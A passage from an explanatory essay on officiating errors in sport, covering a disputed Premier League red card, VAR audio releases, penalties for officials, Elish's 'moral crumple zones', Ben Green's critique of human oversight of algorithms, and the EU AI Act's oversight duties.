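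On 2 December, the Key Match Incidents Panel voted 5–0 that the red card was correct. Its members thought Isak was more likely than the goalkeeper to gain control of the ball, according to *Premier League panel backs Yoro red card decision after ban overturned* (2026).

The standard of review can't explain why the commission and the panel disagreed. The commission could rule against Barrott only for an obvious error, whereas the panel, on its first vote, needed only to think he was wrong. The commission should therefore have been more likely to support him.

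Chance isn't a good explanation either. Suppose all eight people saw the same evidence and voted independently, each with the same probability of supporting the card. The chance that the group of five would all vote one way and the other three would all vote the opposite way is at most 1 in 128. Something about each group probably led its members to vote alike, such as the evidence they saw or what they said to each other before voting.

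The commission and the panel worked from different evidence. United gave the commission footage from several angles and an analysis claiming that Isak would have been at least 1.8 metres short of the ball. Barrott gave no evidence. The panel listens to the conversation between the referee and the VAR and takes nothing from clubs, according to Goal's *Refereeing chaos hits the Premier League*. Adeleye (2026) reports in *Why Yoro's red card against Liverpool was overturned* that the commission couldn't test United's figure and treated it with caution. The league could have someone neutral compute such distances from tracking data, then give both bodies the same file. They would still have to judge what Isak would have done without the foul, but they could stop arguing about how far away the ball was.

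The appeal let Yoro play in the next league match, but it couldn't undo the more than 80 minutes United had played a player short. The league said the two bodies have different functions and can reach different conclusions. That is fair procedurally, but it doesn't help the next referee who sees a similar foul. The bodies had already disagreed about a Brighton player's red card in October. In May 2025 they disagreed the other way round, when the FA rejected Bournemouth's appeal against a red card that the panel thought was wrong.

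### What admitting mistakes costs officials

Releasing the Díaz audio did more good than an apology alone would have. PGMOL's first description, "significant human error", could have covered a badly drawn line or a deliberate wrong decision. The recording ruled out a badly drawn line and made a deliberate wrong decision very hard to believe. It also showed that the replay operator had noticed the mistake, so one simple improvement would be to let the operator tell the referee to hold the restart.

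But publicity doesn't stay on the procedure. ITV reports that England and Cook came under further scrutiny because they had been part of a team officiating in the United Arab Emirates two days before the match. Officials also face accusations of bias when nobody has released any audio. In 2026 a commission gave Fulham's head coach, Marco Silva, a £90,000 fine and a one-match touchline ban for comments about John Brooks, who had been the VAR in a match that March. The comments had implied bias, questioned Brooks's integrity or been personally offensive, according to The FA. (Silva admitted the charge but appealed against the penalty.)

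Hackett, the former referee who complained of "lazy refereeing", wants an official who makes a major error to miss at least seven to ten games. He told Hindustan Times that the break would be for training, not punishment, but an official who loses two months' work would probably see little difference. Harsh penalties for honest mistakes also give officials a reason to hide them. Lee's remark about "the only way out" suggests he feared trouble over a missed call, and he lost his job because he lied.

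A better policy is to be lenient about a mistake that an official reports promptly and severe about a cover-up. The league should also publish audio under a fixed rule, such as releasing it for every review that changes a call and every error the panel finds. If a league chooses the clips itself, as the Premier League did for the three incidents in *Match Officials Mic'd Up Pt 2*, viewers can't tell how typical they are. There doesn't seem to be good evidence on whether publication makes officials quit, so a league that tries this should track how many leave.

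### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this kind of unfair blame. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, blaming this person reduces the damage to the system and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, lost control of the plane.

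One way to test her idea is to ask whether another competent person in the same position would have done the same thing. Adam Beck, the baseball umpire in the Langeliers dispute, passes this test if the Athletics' manager was right about what happened, because any umpire would have announced the ruling he heard. The chair umpire at Wimbledon in 2025 partly passes, because nobody had told him the tracking was off, but he could still have awarded the point.

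Darren England doesn't fit well, because the image was correct, he had access to the initial call, and most VARs would have remembered it. Cook fits better. PGMOL said England announced the result without consulting him, yet Cook missed the same rounds of fixtures as England. Cook wasn't blameless, though, because he shared in the later decision not to tell Hooper.

The Korean umpires tried to reverse Elish's pattern by blaming the machine for a human mistake. Their attempt is a reason to be careful with her idea, because almost anyone who works with an automated system can claim it left him little control. Leagues need a record of what each person saw and heard and what he could do about it. In Korea, the umpires' account was disproved only because they had forgotten about a microphone.

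### Does a human in charge make a bad system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the requirement makes matters worse because an agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person in charge. Green wants agencies to show first that the algorithm suits the task and that people can actually oversee it, and then to put the evidence to public review.

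Gymnastics is probably the clearest place in sport to apply this. If officials nearly always accept the joint angles the system measures, giving them final responsibility for the scores reassures the public but doesn't protect the gymnast. The federation could check whether they do by showing them some wrong angles during training, just as a league could test referees with mistaken VAR recommendations.

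Green's argument applies less to baseball's challenge system, since the league doesn't claim that the umpire supervises the machine. People who can't catch subtle errors may also still catch obvious ones. The replay operator in the Díaz case noticed within seconds that the image and the outcome didn't match. That makes human oversight worth having as an extra safeguard, but a league still has to test the system.

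### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act relies on the kind of oversight that Green doubts. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot signs that it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
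- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the sensitive purposes the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

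Sports officiating isn't on the list, which covers areas such as policing, education, employment, migration and the courts. A system that calls a ball out therefore isn't high-risk merely because a title depends on it. Tracking software that only computes positions by fixed rules that people wrote may not count as AI under the Act. Wimbledon, MLB and the Korean league all play outside the EU.

If Article 14 did apply, baseball's challenge system would have trouble complying, since the umpire can't overrule the machine's reading. That would be a strange result, because letting him overrule it would probably make the calls worse. The article suits decisions in which a person has relevant information that the machine lacks, and an umpire usually has no such information about a pitch half an inch outside the zone.

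A league in the EU could still come under the Act if it uses AI to manage its officials. The employment part of the list includes AI that evaluates workers' performance or helps decide on promotion and dismissal. If a league used AI to grade its referees and decide who keeps the job, the referees might have a legal right to human oversight that players don't have.
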